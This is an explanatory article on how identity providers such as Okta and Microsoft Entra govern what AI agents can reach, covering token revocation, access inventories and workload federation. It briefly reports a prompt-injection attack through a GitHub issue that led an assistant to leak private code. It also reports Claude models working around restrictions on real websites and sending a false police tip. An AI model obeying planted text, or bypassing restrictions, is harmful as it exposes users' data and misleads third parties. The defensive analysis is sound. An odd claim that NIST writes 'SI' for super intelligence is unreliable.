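# Identity providers as a control point for what AI agents can reach

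## What an identity provider controls when software asks for access

An identity provider is a service that authenticates people and software and issues signed statements or tokens that applications trust. Many office workers sign in once each morning, on a page that Okta or Microsoft runs for their employer, and can then open their mail, chat and expenses applications without another password. The employer can grant access in one place and end it there when somebody leaves.

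Okta and Microsoft now both let a company register its AI agents much as it registers new staff, limit what they can reach, and shut them off when something goes wrong. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each one. How much of this control the identity provider can deliver depends on a short series of exchanges between the agent, the provider and the application that holds the data.

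### One request from start to finish

An agent might read the messages in a company's customer-support channels and write a summary each morning. Its request for access follows OAuth 2.0, the standard web applications commonly use to give software limited access.

Before the first run, an administrator registers the agent and records that it may only read messages in the support channels. The agent's program receives an identifier and a workload credential, which is a secret, certificate or signed token that running software uses to prove what it is. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kalyanasundaram, ranks these credentials by strength. The weakest is a plain shared secret, in effect a password for software. Certificates that both ends check when they connect are stronger. The strongest is a private key that the agent uses to sign a short statement,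 so no secret crosses the network.

At seven in the morning, the program starts and sends its credential to the authorization server, the service that issues access tokens for a given application. It also requests a scope, a label for a kind of access, here "read messages". In the simplest set-up, the company's identity provider is also the authorization server. It checks that the credential is genuine, that nobody has disabled the agent, and that the administrator granted this scope. It may also apply conditional access rules, such as one that blocks any agent with a high risk rating. If the request passes these checks, the server returns an access token, a time-limited credential that lasts one hour in this example.

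The agent sends the token to the chat application with its request for messages. The application checks that the token includes the required scope and returns the messages. The identity provider has made only one decision so far, which was to issue the token at seven o'clock. Any finer control over what the agent can read is up to the chat application. If that application offers only a general scope for reading messages and can't restrict an agent to certain channels, the administrator's rule about support channels is not enforced.

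When its access token expires after an hour, the agent needs a new one. An agent that works under its own permissions presents its workload credential again. An agent that works for a particular person often holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the authorization server issued when that person agreed to the access. The agent can use it to get new access tokens even while the person is asleep, but it has to request one from the authorization server every hour, and the server can refuse each time.

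Many agents reach applications through a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP's authorization rules cover only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. The server has to authenticate to the application some other way, and in October 2025 developers often wrote custom code for that.

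### Checking a token with and without the issuer

A self-contained token contains the name of its issuer, the agent it belongs to, the application it is for, its scope and its expiry time. The issuer signs this information with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The chat application, which has already fetched the public key, uses it to check the signature. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that information, so changing a single character makes it fail. The application doesn't need to contact the issuer during the check, so the check works even while the issuer is offline.

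The drawback is that the token does not reflect changes made after it was issued. Suppose a token runs from 7:00 to 8:00 and an administrator disables the agent at 7:05. The signature is still valid and the token has not expired, so the application keeps returning messages for another 55 minutes unless it receives some other signal. In general, a token issued at time *t* with lifetime *L* outlasts a shut-off at time *s* by *t* + *L* − *s*, which is at worst *L*. Shorter lifetimes narrow the gap but increase traffic to the authorization server.

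An opaque token is a random string that the application can't interpret. Each time the token is used, the application sends it to the issuer, which reports whether it is still valid and what it allows. If the administrator disables the agent at 7:05 and the issuer cancels its tokens, the next lookup fails. Every request requires a network round trip, and an outage at the issuer stops every application that depends on the lookup. Engineers often let the application cache the issuer's reply for a few minutes, so a canceled token can keep working for that long.

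Who issues the token matters because many software vendors run their own authorization servers. If the chat vendor does, the application checks an opaque token against the vendor's records, and a change at the customer's identity provider does not alter those records until a person or an automatic signal notifies the vendor.

Most tokens of either kind are bearer tokens, meaning that whoever holds one can use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses this problem in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. Developers leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds a copy can use it. Among other things, the post recommends a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key.

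### Why an agent is harder to govern than a fixed program

Security teams use the term "non-human identity" for any account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person, such as a service account, API key or agent identity. According to an industry report cited by Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, there are roughly 144 non-human identities for every human one, and the great majority have more privileges than they need. The ratio surely varies from firm to firm, but companies already govern these identities badly, and agents are adding to their number.

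Most of these identities belong to fixed programs. A payroll export makes the same calls every night, and an engineer can read its code and list the permissions it needs. An agent's calls, however, depend on what it reads at run time. In an example from South, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. Nobody could have listed those calls beforehand, so administrators are tempted to grant broad access.

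An agent may also read hostile text. In May 2025, security researchers planted instructions in a public GitHub issue and got an AI assistant to copy data out of its user's private code repositories. The attack didn't require a flaw in the code. Kalyanasundaram writes that the assistant had more access than the task required, and that narrower, single-purpose tokens would have limited the attack. That seems right, because a token that opened only the public repository would have given the assistant no private data to copy.

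An agent may act for several people at once, which OAuth's designers did not plan for. They had in mind on-behalf-of access, in which software uses some of one person's permissions and the token names that person as its subject. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can look up salaries because the officer can, and everyone in the channel sees its answers. There is no standard way to restrict the agent to information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

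Agents can also start other agents and give them part of the work. Each new agent needs a credential, and the quickest way to provide one is to pass along the parent agent's token. The application that receives the token then cannot distinguish the parent from the child.

### Three conditions for real control

An identity provider is a control point for an agent only if the agent's access must pass through the provider, the provider can refuse that access, and the refusal takes effect soon enough.

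An agent can easily get access without going through the identity provider. For example, a developer can create an API key on the chat application's own settings page and paste it into the agent. South also points to agents that operate a web browser as a person would and so bypass the controls on programmatic access.

An identity provider can refuse access to an agent specifically only if it can tell the agent apart from everything else. When an agent uses its user's session, the provider must lock out both or neither. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can disable it or remove a single scope while the user keeps working. The provider can still refuse only the requests it receives. It can deny an agent a token to read messages, but it does not control what the agent later writes in a summary or where the agent sends it.

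How quickly access must end after an identity is disabled depends on how fast its user can act. With 55 minutes of leftover access, an employee might download some files, while an agent that makes ten calls a second could make 33,000 calls. Products in this field advertise a kill switch, usually a button that disables the agent's identity. Whether it works as one depends on how long the agent's access lasts after someone presses the button.

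South suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, so that it can do only a known amount of damage if it is revoked late. This fits agents better than a time limit does. But enforcing the cap requires a total count, which servers don't have if each one checks a self-contained token independently. Sharing a counter between them brings back the network round trip that self-contained tokens were supposed to save.

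### Where existing standards work and where they fall short

In the OpenID Foundation's paper, South finds that existing OAuth methods work well in the simplest case, where an agent works within a single trust domain while its user waits. A trust domain is a set of systems under one administration that accept the same issuer's credentials. The paper's example is an office assistant that queries the customer database, updates a project tracker and fetches documents from an internal knowledge base. One IT department manages the permissions and one identity provider serves all three tools, so the department has a fair chance of meeting all three conditions.

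South describes a financial adviser agent that works across company boundaries, gathering a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider can confirm both the agent's identity and its permissions at all three. The investment platform needs proof that the customer delegated this access at the bank. The paper lists several candidate solutions, including the draft standard ID-JAG. Under ID-JAG, an identity provider signs a statement that a client exchanges for an access token at another company's application.

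Even inside one company, an access token tied to a person's login session will not last long enough for some jobs. An agent setting up a new employee, for example, may need days or weeks to order hardware, create accounts and enrol the person in benefits. The paper proposes giving the agent a durable identity, separate from that of the person who started the job, but acknowledges that such an identity is also a much more valuable target for attackers.

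Repeated delegation is the hardest of these problems. If a person authorizes agent A, which hands a task to agent B, which hands part of it to agent C, the application that C contacts ought to be able to verify the whole chain back to the person. Permissions ought to narrow at each step. South compares two ways of doing this:

- With OAuth Token Exchange, an agent goes back to the authorization server for each narrower token. Policy stays in one place and revocation is simpler, but every step adds delay.
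- With formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder of a token makes a narrower one by itself, offline. This is fast, and there is then no clear way to recall the copies further down the chain when the person withdraws consent.

This choice is similar to the one between opaque and self-contained tokens, except that access that remains after revocation can now spread. Revocation in these chains is "largely unsolved", according to the paper.

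*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, largely agrees that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well but lacks support for longer chains. It also finds no mapping between OAuth scopes and what an agent is capable of doing. The two papers disagree about Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which an agent sends an approval request to a person's phone and waits. The OpenID paper recommends it for sensitive steps in long jobs, while *AI Identity* objects that it cannot keep up with the rate at which autonomous agents act. They can both be right, because a person can approve one unusual signing bonus but can't sensibly approve hundreds of bid changes a minute. The OpenID paper itself warns that people who face too many prompts start approving them by reflex.

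The paper is more than a year old, and the basic questions are still open. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a recent meeting of the engineers who write the OAuth standards. Flanagan adds that much of the discussion was not particularly new.

### What NIST proposed and what it has done since

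NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for reproducing them. On 5 February 2026, it proposed doing this for AI agents in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would show how to distinguish agents from people, grant them rights, link their actions to the person who delegated the work, log what they do and track the data they take in. It would rely mainly on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. The candidate settings were office work, security operations and software development, and the planned result was a practice guide based on working systems in NIST's laboratories.

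The paper consists largely of questions, some of which address what makes agents hard to govern. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They limited the first round to enterprise uses, where a company has more control over its agents and the systems they touch, and left external agents from untrusted sources for later. That is a sensible place to start, but it keeps the project close to the case that the OpenID paper had already found manageable.

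The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's August post was the first to draw on them, and most of the problems it describes would have been familiar twenty years ago. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys and broad access, and run them under an employee's local account. Companies rely on human approval so heavily that reviewers stop reading what they approve. The post recommends that companies build on established standards and examine their current identity practices closely before they add agents.

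One commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, disagreed. They argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including the operators, key management and policy systems. Any other company that accepts the agent has to trust all of these too, and there is more to trust as agents from different companies work together. The commenter has a stake in the question, but the argument is fair, and better tokens alone do not address it.

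On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, apparently the finished version of a draft that the August post recommended. The guidelines are not specific to agents. They advise government agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

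NIST has also published a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"), still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. Galluzzo's notice for the 10 November talk also called the demonstration project "planned".

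NIST also made a separate request for information on the security of agents in general. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues) covers the replies to that request, not the 600 replies on identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026) replied to the security request in March and described the identity layer on which agents depend as "still maturing". Companies buying agent identity products now are buying them before NIST has built a working example for them to copy.

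## Finding agents and the access routes the provider cannot see

An agent identity product starts with an empty register. Before a company can govern its agents through the identity provider, it has to find them and every route by which each one reaches data. Even if an administrator registers an agent, gives it narrow scopes and reviews them every quarter, the agent's code may still contain a key that gives it full rights to the same application.

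Organizations often have more agents than one team can remember. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports on data that the security company Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms. Thiemann (2026), in *AI Agents and Identity Security*, reports a higher figure, an average of 22 agent projects per organization, from a survey of 400 IT and security professionals in North America that the research firm Omdia ran for BeyondTrust, an identity security vendor. The figures probably differ partly because Nudge counted the agents it could detect, while Omdia asked about projects, each of which can include several agents. A few heavy users can also raise an average more than a median.

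### Building the inventory

The inventory takes four steps:

1. List the agents, with the platform each one runs on and a person who answers for it.
2. List every route from each agent to data or to an action. An agent that can enter the billing system with either a token or a key has two routes there. If it works through an MCP server, include the credentials that the server uses. Include public websites too, although they need no credential.
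3. For each route, record the credential, who issued it, whose name is on it, what else uses it, and the most damaging thing it allows.
4. Mark whether the identity provider issues or brokers the credential.

A provider issues a credential when it creates the token, and brokers one when another service created the credential but the agent has to get it from the provider. Okta's product for AI agents, for example, can keep an application's secret in a vault and release it on demand. An agent that receives the secret may be able to keep a copy, which weakens the provider's control. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a gateway adds the credential to each request to the application, so the agent never holds it.

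Some routes need to be marked separately because the provider issued the access to a person. According to Markovic, agents often run on the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them. If a sales manager builds an agent inside the customer database, it can reach whatever the manager can reach. The provider has no separate agent to disable, the agent's actions appear in the logs under the manager's name, and the agent may keep its access after the manager changes jobs. IT Pro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that more than two-thirds of organizations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity company Aembit, could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

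On a shared account, cutting off one agent also breaks every other program that uses the account, so organizations have good reason to hesitate in an emergency. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, 21% said their organizations govern agents' access with shared credentials or service accounts that have broad permissions.

The marks are easy to get wrong, so it's worth checking them against the provider's log by having the agent use a single route for longer than one access token lasts. If the agent keeps getting data and the log shows no token request, the route runs outside the provider, regardless of the product's documentation.

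### Routes that avoid the provider

API keys are the clearest example. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity provider, conditional access "only protects resources secured by Microsoft Entra ID". An agent with an API key "bypasses the Microsoft Entra ID authentication and token issuance pipeline entirely", so the policies don't apply to it. The application checks the key against its own records without contacting Entra. Even if an administrator uses conditional access to block every high-risk agent, the key will work until someone deletes it in the application that issued it.

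Passwords in code work the same way, and they spread more easily. Orchid Security's *The Identity Gap* (2026) reports that 36% of the applications it analyzed had readable credentials in a configuration file. Orchid, which sells tools for finding such flaws, points out that agents read configuration files. A coding agent with access to a repository may find a password nobody meant to give it. The second step of the inventory should cover the credentials an agent can read as well as the ones it was set up with.

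An application can also have accounts of its own. An engineer might create a user such as "reporting-bot" on the application's settings page and choose its password there. The account never appears in the company's directory, so disabling the agent at the provider doesn't disable this account. Orchid says the common excuses for local logins are that a contractor needed access or that the application didn't support single sign-on.

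Direct grants between two cloud applications are harder to notice. An employee clicks "allow", and an AI tool can then read their files or messages. Nudge found such integrations with Anthropic in 74% of organizations and with OpenAI in 67%. The data moves between the cloud services without crossing the company's network, and the grant lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole such grants from the AI chat tool Drift and used them to take data from hundreds of companies. The identity provider controls a grant only if it issues the tokens. Entra does this for a mailbox it protects, but not for a project tracker with its own authorization server.

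A browser agent may need no grant. When a person signs in, the application gives the browser a cookie that keeps the session open, and the browser sends that same cookie with each request the agent makes. The provider can end the session early in some applications, but that also locks the person out.

Public websites are the last gap. They accept requests from anyone, so there is no credential for the provider to withhold.

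### How discovery tools find unregistered agents

Security leaders are divided on whether they could complete the first step of the inventory. In Okta's survey of security executives, 47% were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment. In Omdia's survey, 51% claimed complete visibility into how their agents connect to other agents and to MCP servers. Thiemann expects that to change as companies learn more about the agents their staff use without approval.

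There is some evidence that the confidence is misplaced. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers, 90% of the executives were confident about their visibility into AI tools, while 52% of the workers had used one for work without explicit approval. This contrast is weaker evidence than Okta suggests. All of the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so they don't represent whole workforces, and an unapproved chatbot is not necessarily an agent with access to anything.

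Discovery tools look for traces that agents leave, and each kind of trace comes from only some access routes. The most direct trace is the consent record, which the service that issues the tokens creates when a user grants a tool access. A discovery tool can collect those records or watch for the consent page in the browser. When Okta's agent product went on general sale, it used the browser method to detect new grants in managed Chrome browsers. This method misses grants made before monitoring began, grants made in other browsers (Okta said that support for more was coming) and anything an employee approves on a home computer. It also misses API keys, because using one doesn't involve a consent page.

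Network monitoring can detect a laptop calling an AI service or an MCP server answering requests, and a tool on the laptop can find the agent program itself. Neither detects an agent that runs inside a vendor's cloud and connects only to other clouds. To find MCP servers, 65% of Omdia's respondents scan cloud settings and internet-exposed systems, 59% use network discovery, 58% use tools on devices or in containers, and only 29% keep a manual register. After finding a server, somebody still has to work out which agents use it and what credentials it holds.

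Imports from agent platforms give the cleanest data, since each platform already has a list of its own agents. Okta's product launched with imports from Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and ServiceNow, and by June 2026 Okta also listed Microsoft. But Nudge's customers commonly had agents in Atlassian's Rovo, Zapier, Claude Managed Agents, Cursor and ChatGPT, none of which is on Okta's list. Nudge's customers may not be typical, and Okta has promised more integrations, but a company relying only on these imports could miss most of the agents its employees had built.

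Even on a supported platform, a team can deploy an agent without registering it with the provider. Okta describes this as a common failure with Bedrock, and offers a separate product that searches clouds and MCP networks for such agents and tries to match each one to an owner. A sensible company would combine several of these methods, scan its code for keys, and ask the administrators of its main applications to export their lists of local accounts and keys. Collecting these lists is tedious and isn't marketed as AI security, but it reveals access routes that consent records and network monitoring miss.

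### Counts of non-human identities

Orchid also claims in its report that 67% of non-human accounts are invisible to identity teams, meaning that they exist, sign in and get their permissions inside an application, with no link to a central directory or identity provider. The figure comes from data on applications at large organizations in North America and Europe between April 2025 and March 2026. Measured accounts are better evidence than executives' opinions, but Orchid doesn't say how many applications or organizations it covered. It also doesn't separate AI agents from ordinary scripts and service accounts, so we can't tell from the figure what share of agents the provider misses, only what kind of environment companies are putting them into.

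Orchid's other numbers are harder to interpret. Orchid Security's press release *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged* (2026) puts invisible identity ahead of visible identity by 57% to 43%, but the report uses 57% for a different measure, the share of applications that are not directly integrated with a secure identity provider. The report's web page also puts the share of applications with a login path around the provider at 44%, without explaining why this is lower than 57%.

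Estimates of the number of machine identities per human identity vary widely. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), based on a survey of 2,930 security leaders, gives a figure of 109. Orchid cites analysts who put it between 40 and 80, and Kalyanasundaram cited 144. These totals include every certificate and service account, and a company can learn more by spending a week counting its own machine identities.

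### Counts of agent incidents

Surveys from 2026 put the share of organizations with agent incidents anywhere from 23% to 88%, largely because their questions differed. Okta asked executives whether their organization had experienced "any AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past 12 months, and 58% said yes. That question includes near misses and AI that isn't an agent, such as a chatbot into which someone pastes a contract. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of organizations had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one. The same data can therefore be reported as 35% or about three in five, depending on whether suspected incidents are counted.

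Omdia's survey has the lowest figure. Asked what had influenced their organizations' plans for securing agents, 23% of respondents named an internal security incident involving an agent, and 5% called it the main reason. Some organizations may have had an incident without listing it, so 23% is best read as a minimum for that sample.

Some surveys asked about agents' behavior instead. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research by the analyst firm EMA. In Akeyless' *2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security* (2026), a survey of 400 security and IT leaders, 45% said agents had already accessed data they shouldn't have. An agent that opens the wrong folder and does nothing with it could count toward both figures, though many security teams would not call that an incident.

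The highest figure, reported in Kelly (2026), *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year*, comes from the software company ServiceNow. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Gravitee, another vendor. Okta's product page also gives 88%, but for "confirmed or suspected" incidents, and doesn't name the survey.

According to the summary of *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026, TechTarget), 41% of organizations say that an agent led to a security incident. "Led to" is a stricter test than a close call, because the agent has to be a cause. But the summary doesn't give the sample, sponsor or question, so the figure deserves little weight until someone can match it to a survey.

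Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) reports that victims cited weak management of non-human identities in 41% of identity breaches. ASIS International's wording of the category includes API keys in code and orphaned service accounts. The breaches need not involve AI. This figure is unrelated to the earlier 41%, and it is more useful for the inventory because it connects access routes outside the provider to actual break-ins.

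Nearly all of these sponsors sell something that would help, and people who have had an incident may be more willing to answer a survey about them. Going by the firmer answers, perhaps a quarter to a third of organizations have had a confirmed security incident involving AI. Estimates above half seem to depend on counting suspected incidents, near misses or agents that merely went beyond their intended tasks.

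### Ten routes, six of them covered

Suppose that a company finishes its inventory, and the agent that summarizes customer-support messages turns out to have ten routes:

| What the agent can do | Credential | Who issues it | Under the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read support channels | Access token | Identity provider | Yes |
| Read open support tickets | Access token | Identity provider | Yes |
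| Read help articles | Access token | Identity provider | Yes |
| Read the team calendar | Access token | Identity provider | Yes |
| Look up staff names | Access token | Identity provider | Yes |
| Email the morning summary | Access token | Identity provider | Yes |
| Administer the billing system | Administrator's API key | Billing application | No |
| Check stock levels | Password in the agent's code | Warehouse database | No |
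| Read product manuals | Grant approved by an employee | Document application | No |
| Use public websites | None | None | No |

The provider covers six of the ten routes, so a dashboard would show 60% coverage. Suppose the open tickets concern 2,000 customers, while the billing system holds records on all 200,000 and lets an administrator issue refunds. When the security team disables the agent at the provider, the six covered routes close as their tokens expire. The API key still opens the records of all 200,000 customers, including the 2,000 with open tickets, so the agent can affect as many customers as before. If the key can also create other keys, the list of routes may already be out of date.

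A team can also raise the percentage more by doing less useful work. Connecting the agent to four more harmless applications through the provider raises coverage to 10 routes out of 14, or 71%, without reducing the danger. Replacing the administrator's key with a token from the provider that can only read the invoices of customers with open tickets raises coverage to just 70%. But if the provider then shut the agent off, the agent would lose all access to customer records once its tokens expired, because none of the three remaining routes leads to them. It's better to ask what an agent could still do after the provider had disabled it, and to start with the route that would let it do the most harm.

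An agent can do harm even on the public websites, which look like the safest entry in the table on that test because they hold none of the company's data. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a July case covered by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

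Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In September, it had described more aggressive behavior by its models during cybersecurity exercises, which it thought unlikely to arise in ordinary use. But the October report also covered the company's internal use of Claude.

An agent can submit a form that takes tips from the public without a company token, so an identity provider can't block the submission. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a network control. Microsoft also sells network controls for agents, but they require a separate product, Entra Internet Access. For this kind of route, the inventory should name the team that runs the agent's network, because that team can close the route.

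## Giving each agent its own identity and credential

Many agents in a finished inventory will be running on an employee's login or on an account that several programs share. The next step is to give each one an identity that the provider can recognize and switch off separately. An identity is only a directory entry, so the agent also needs a credential to prove that the entry is its own. Products handle identities and credentials differently. Microsoft's gives every agent an identity but keeps the credential elsewhere.

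### Whose name is on the token

An administrator first has to decide whether the agent acts as itself, on behalf of a person, or through its own user account, all of which Entra supports.

The agent that summarizes support messages every morning would act as itself, since nobody is signed in when it runs. In Microsoft's token format, the agent is then the token's subject, and its permissions appear in a field called "roles". An administrator has to approve these permissions, which usually apply across the whole organization, so an agent with permission to read mail can read everyone's mail unless somebody restricts it.

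An assistant that answers questions about an employee's calendar would act on the employee's behalf. The token names the employee as the subject, and a separate field identifies the agent as the actor. The agent can use only the permissions it has for this purpose, and only on data the employee can already reach. Auth0, an identity service that Okta owns, also keeps the person as the subject and identifies the agent in a field called "act".

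Some systems accept only users, so an agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams channel needs a user account. Microsoft offers a special type that belongs permanently to one agent, and advises against using an ordinary employee account. An agent can't complete a sign-in check designed for a person with a phone, and a process that removes departed staff might remove the agent's access by mistake.

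| | As itself | On behalf of a person | Through its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the token | The agent | The person | The agent's user account |
| Permissions that apply | The agent's own, often across the organization | The agent's delegated permissions, within what the person can reach | The agent's delegated permissions, within what the account can reach |
| What a log shows | A program | The person, plus the agent if the log records the actor | A user, plus the agent if the log records the actor |
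| Effect of disabling the agent's identity | The agent gets no new tokens | The agent gets no new tokens, and the person keeps working | The agent gets no new tokens, even through the account |

One agent can use more than one of these methods, for example if it runs a nightly job and also answers employees during the day. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, ran the same agent in all three ways and decoded the tokens. When it acted as itself, it had permission to read the profiles of all users. When it acted for a person or through its user account, the token contained a permission to read groups, which the agent had inherited from its template. An access review of only one kind of token would have missed some of the agent's permissions.

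Microsoft's pages conflict on how well the logs identify agents. The FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default and tells administrators to look up each object's ID. A page on logging describes an "agentType" field that marks agents in the audit log and a filter for finding them in the sign-in log. The FAQ may be out of date. An administrator can check by having a test agent change a record in each of the three ways, then asking a colleague who has only the logs to work out which agent did it. The test should include the application's own log, because Entra can put the agent's ID in a token, but the application's developer decides whether to record it.

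According to the same FAQ, agents also can't use Entra's sign-in pages, so they can't use single sign-on. An application that offers only a browser login therefore can't accept an agent identity, and Microsoft advises using a web API instead. If the application has no suitable API, the team will be tempted to go back to a local account with a password.

### Replacing stored secrets with federation

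Moving an agent's password from a configuration file into a secrets manager helps, but the agent then needs a credential to open it. Workload identity federation avoids this by relying on the platform that runs the agent. A cloud platform already has a record of which account it attached to the agent, and it can sign a statement identifying that account.

Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* describes how this works for a program that runs on Google Cloud and calls Anthropic's Claude models:

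1. An administrator registers Google with Anthropic as a trusted issuer. They also write a rule that links a particular Google service account to a service account at Anthropic.
2. The program requests an identity token from Google's metadata server, which programs on Google's machines can contact without a password. Google signs a token that identifies the attached service account.
3. The program sends this token to Anthropic. As Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains, Anthropic checks the signature against the issuer's published keys and compares the token's contents with the rule.
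4. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token for its own service account. The program includes it with every request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

Anthropic acts as the identity provider here. Its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* lists AWS, Azure, Kubernetes, GitHub and Okta among the other issuers Anthropic accepts. OpenAI offers a similar exchange for its own services. The exchange never creates an account, so an administrator must first create or choose one.

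With federation, there is no permanent key for a developer to paste into code. Security depends on the platform and on how carefully someone wrote the rule for which identities to accept. If the rule accepts every service account in a Google Cloud project, a forgotten test script in that project can get the agent's access. A simple test is to attempt the token exchange from another program in the same project, which should fail.

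Federation doesn't protect against an attacker who can already run commands inside the agent's environment, because the attacker can request a token just as the agent does. It does prevent the attacker from stealing a key that would still work six months later.

### SPIFFE

A company that runs software on several clouds and in its own data centers has to handle a different kind of platform token in each place. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives all the company's software one form of identity. Each workload gets a name made up of its trust domain and a path, so the summarizing agent might be "support/summarizer" in the company's production domain. Each workload proves its name with a short-lived certificate or signed token.

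SPIRE, a widely used open-source implementation, issues these in several steps. An operator first records the name and properties of the program that should have it, such as its Kubernetes service account or the operating-system user it runs under. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, often with evidence from the cloud platform.

When the agent starts, it contacts the helper over a local connection without presenting a secret. The helper gets the details of the calling process from the operating system and compares them with the operator's record. If they match, the helper gives the agent a certificate or token that the central server has signed. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes, and the helper renews certificates automatically.

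The certificate is safer because the token is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use, but the token is easier to pass through proxies. OpenAI's exchange accepts SPIFFE tokens, so a company can use the same system for its internal services and for at least one outside supplier.

SPIFFE identifies the program that is calling but not the person it is working for, and the receiving application still has to decide what to allow. SPIFFE also can't distinguish between agents that run inside one process. If an agent platform runs 20 agents that way, the helper identifies them as a single caller, and all 20 can use the same certificate.

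### Four objects in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra can give those 20 agents separate identities even though they share a credential. It does so with four types of object:

- The blueprint is the template. It holds the credentials for all the agents that come from it.
- The blueprint principal is the blueprint's account in one tenant, which is an organization's own instance of Entra. It obtains tokens and creates agents there.
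- The agent identity is the account of one agent, with its own permissions.
- The agent user is the optional user account described above. An agent identity can have only one.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) shows that creating a blueprint in Microsoft's administration website also creates the principal and a first agent identity. In June 2026, adding an agent user still required a call to Microsoft's API.

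In Entra, only the blueprint can hold credentials. Compass Security tried to add them directly to a blueprint principal and to an agent identity, and Entra rejected both attempts. This restriction helps because attackers have often added their own secret to an obscure program account and signed in with it. However, an agent identity cannot sign in without its blueprint.

The morning summary agent therefore needs two exchanges to get an access token. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets them out:

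1. The program sends the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an exchange token, which is good only for the next step.
2. The program presents the exchange token as the agent identity's credential and requests access to the chat application. Entra checks that the token came from this agent's own blueprint, then issues an access token in the agent's name with the agent's permissions.

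The chat application receives only the final token. If the agent acts for a person, the program also sends that person's token in the second exchange. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the checks Entra makes on the combination. An agent that acts through its user account needs one more exchange. Microsoft recommends its own code libraries because developers who write these steps by hand tend to make mistakes.

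The blueprint's credential can be a secret, a certificate or a federated credential. Microsoft advises against secrets in production and prefers a managed identity, where Azure confirms the running program's identity. This is another use of workload identity federation, so the company running the agent doesn't have to store a secret.

### Separate identities with a shared credential

Suppose the support agent and a payroll agent come from the same blueprint. They have different permissions and separate log entries, and an administrator can disable either one. But the support agent's program has access to a credential that can also be used to request the payroll agent's exchange token. If hostile text in a support message led the support agent to run an attacker's commands, the attacker might be able to act as the payroll agent. Someone who takes over the blueprint can act as every agent under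 it.

For this reason, Microsoft recommends one blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that a single break-in would compromise anyway. Agents that share a runtime, a file system and secrets can share a blueprint. The payroll agent should have its own blueprint and run in a separate environment, because a second blueprint adds little protection if both credentials are on the same machine. To test the separation, an engineer can try to get the payroll agent's exchange token from the support agent's environment.

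A software vendor can also publish a blueprint for its customers. The agent identities then belong to the customer's tenant, while the vendor holds the credential that signs them in. The customer can limit or disable its own agents, but it can't rotate that credential and depends on the vendor to protect it.

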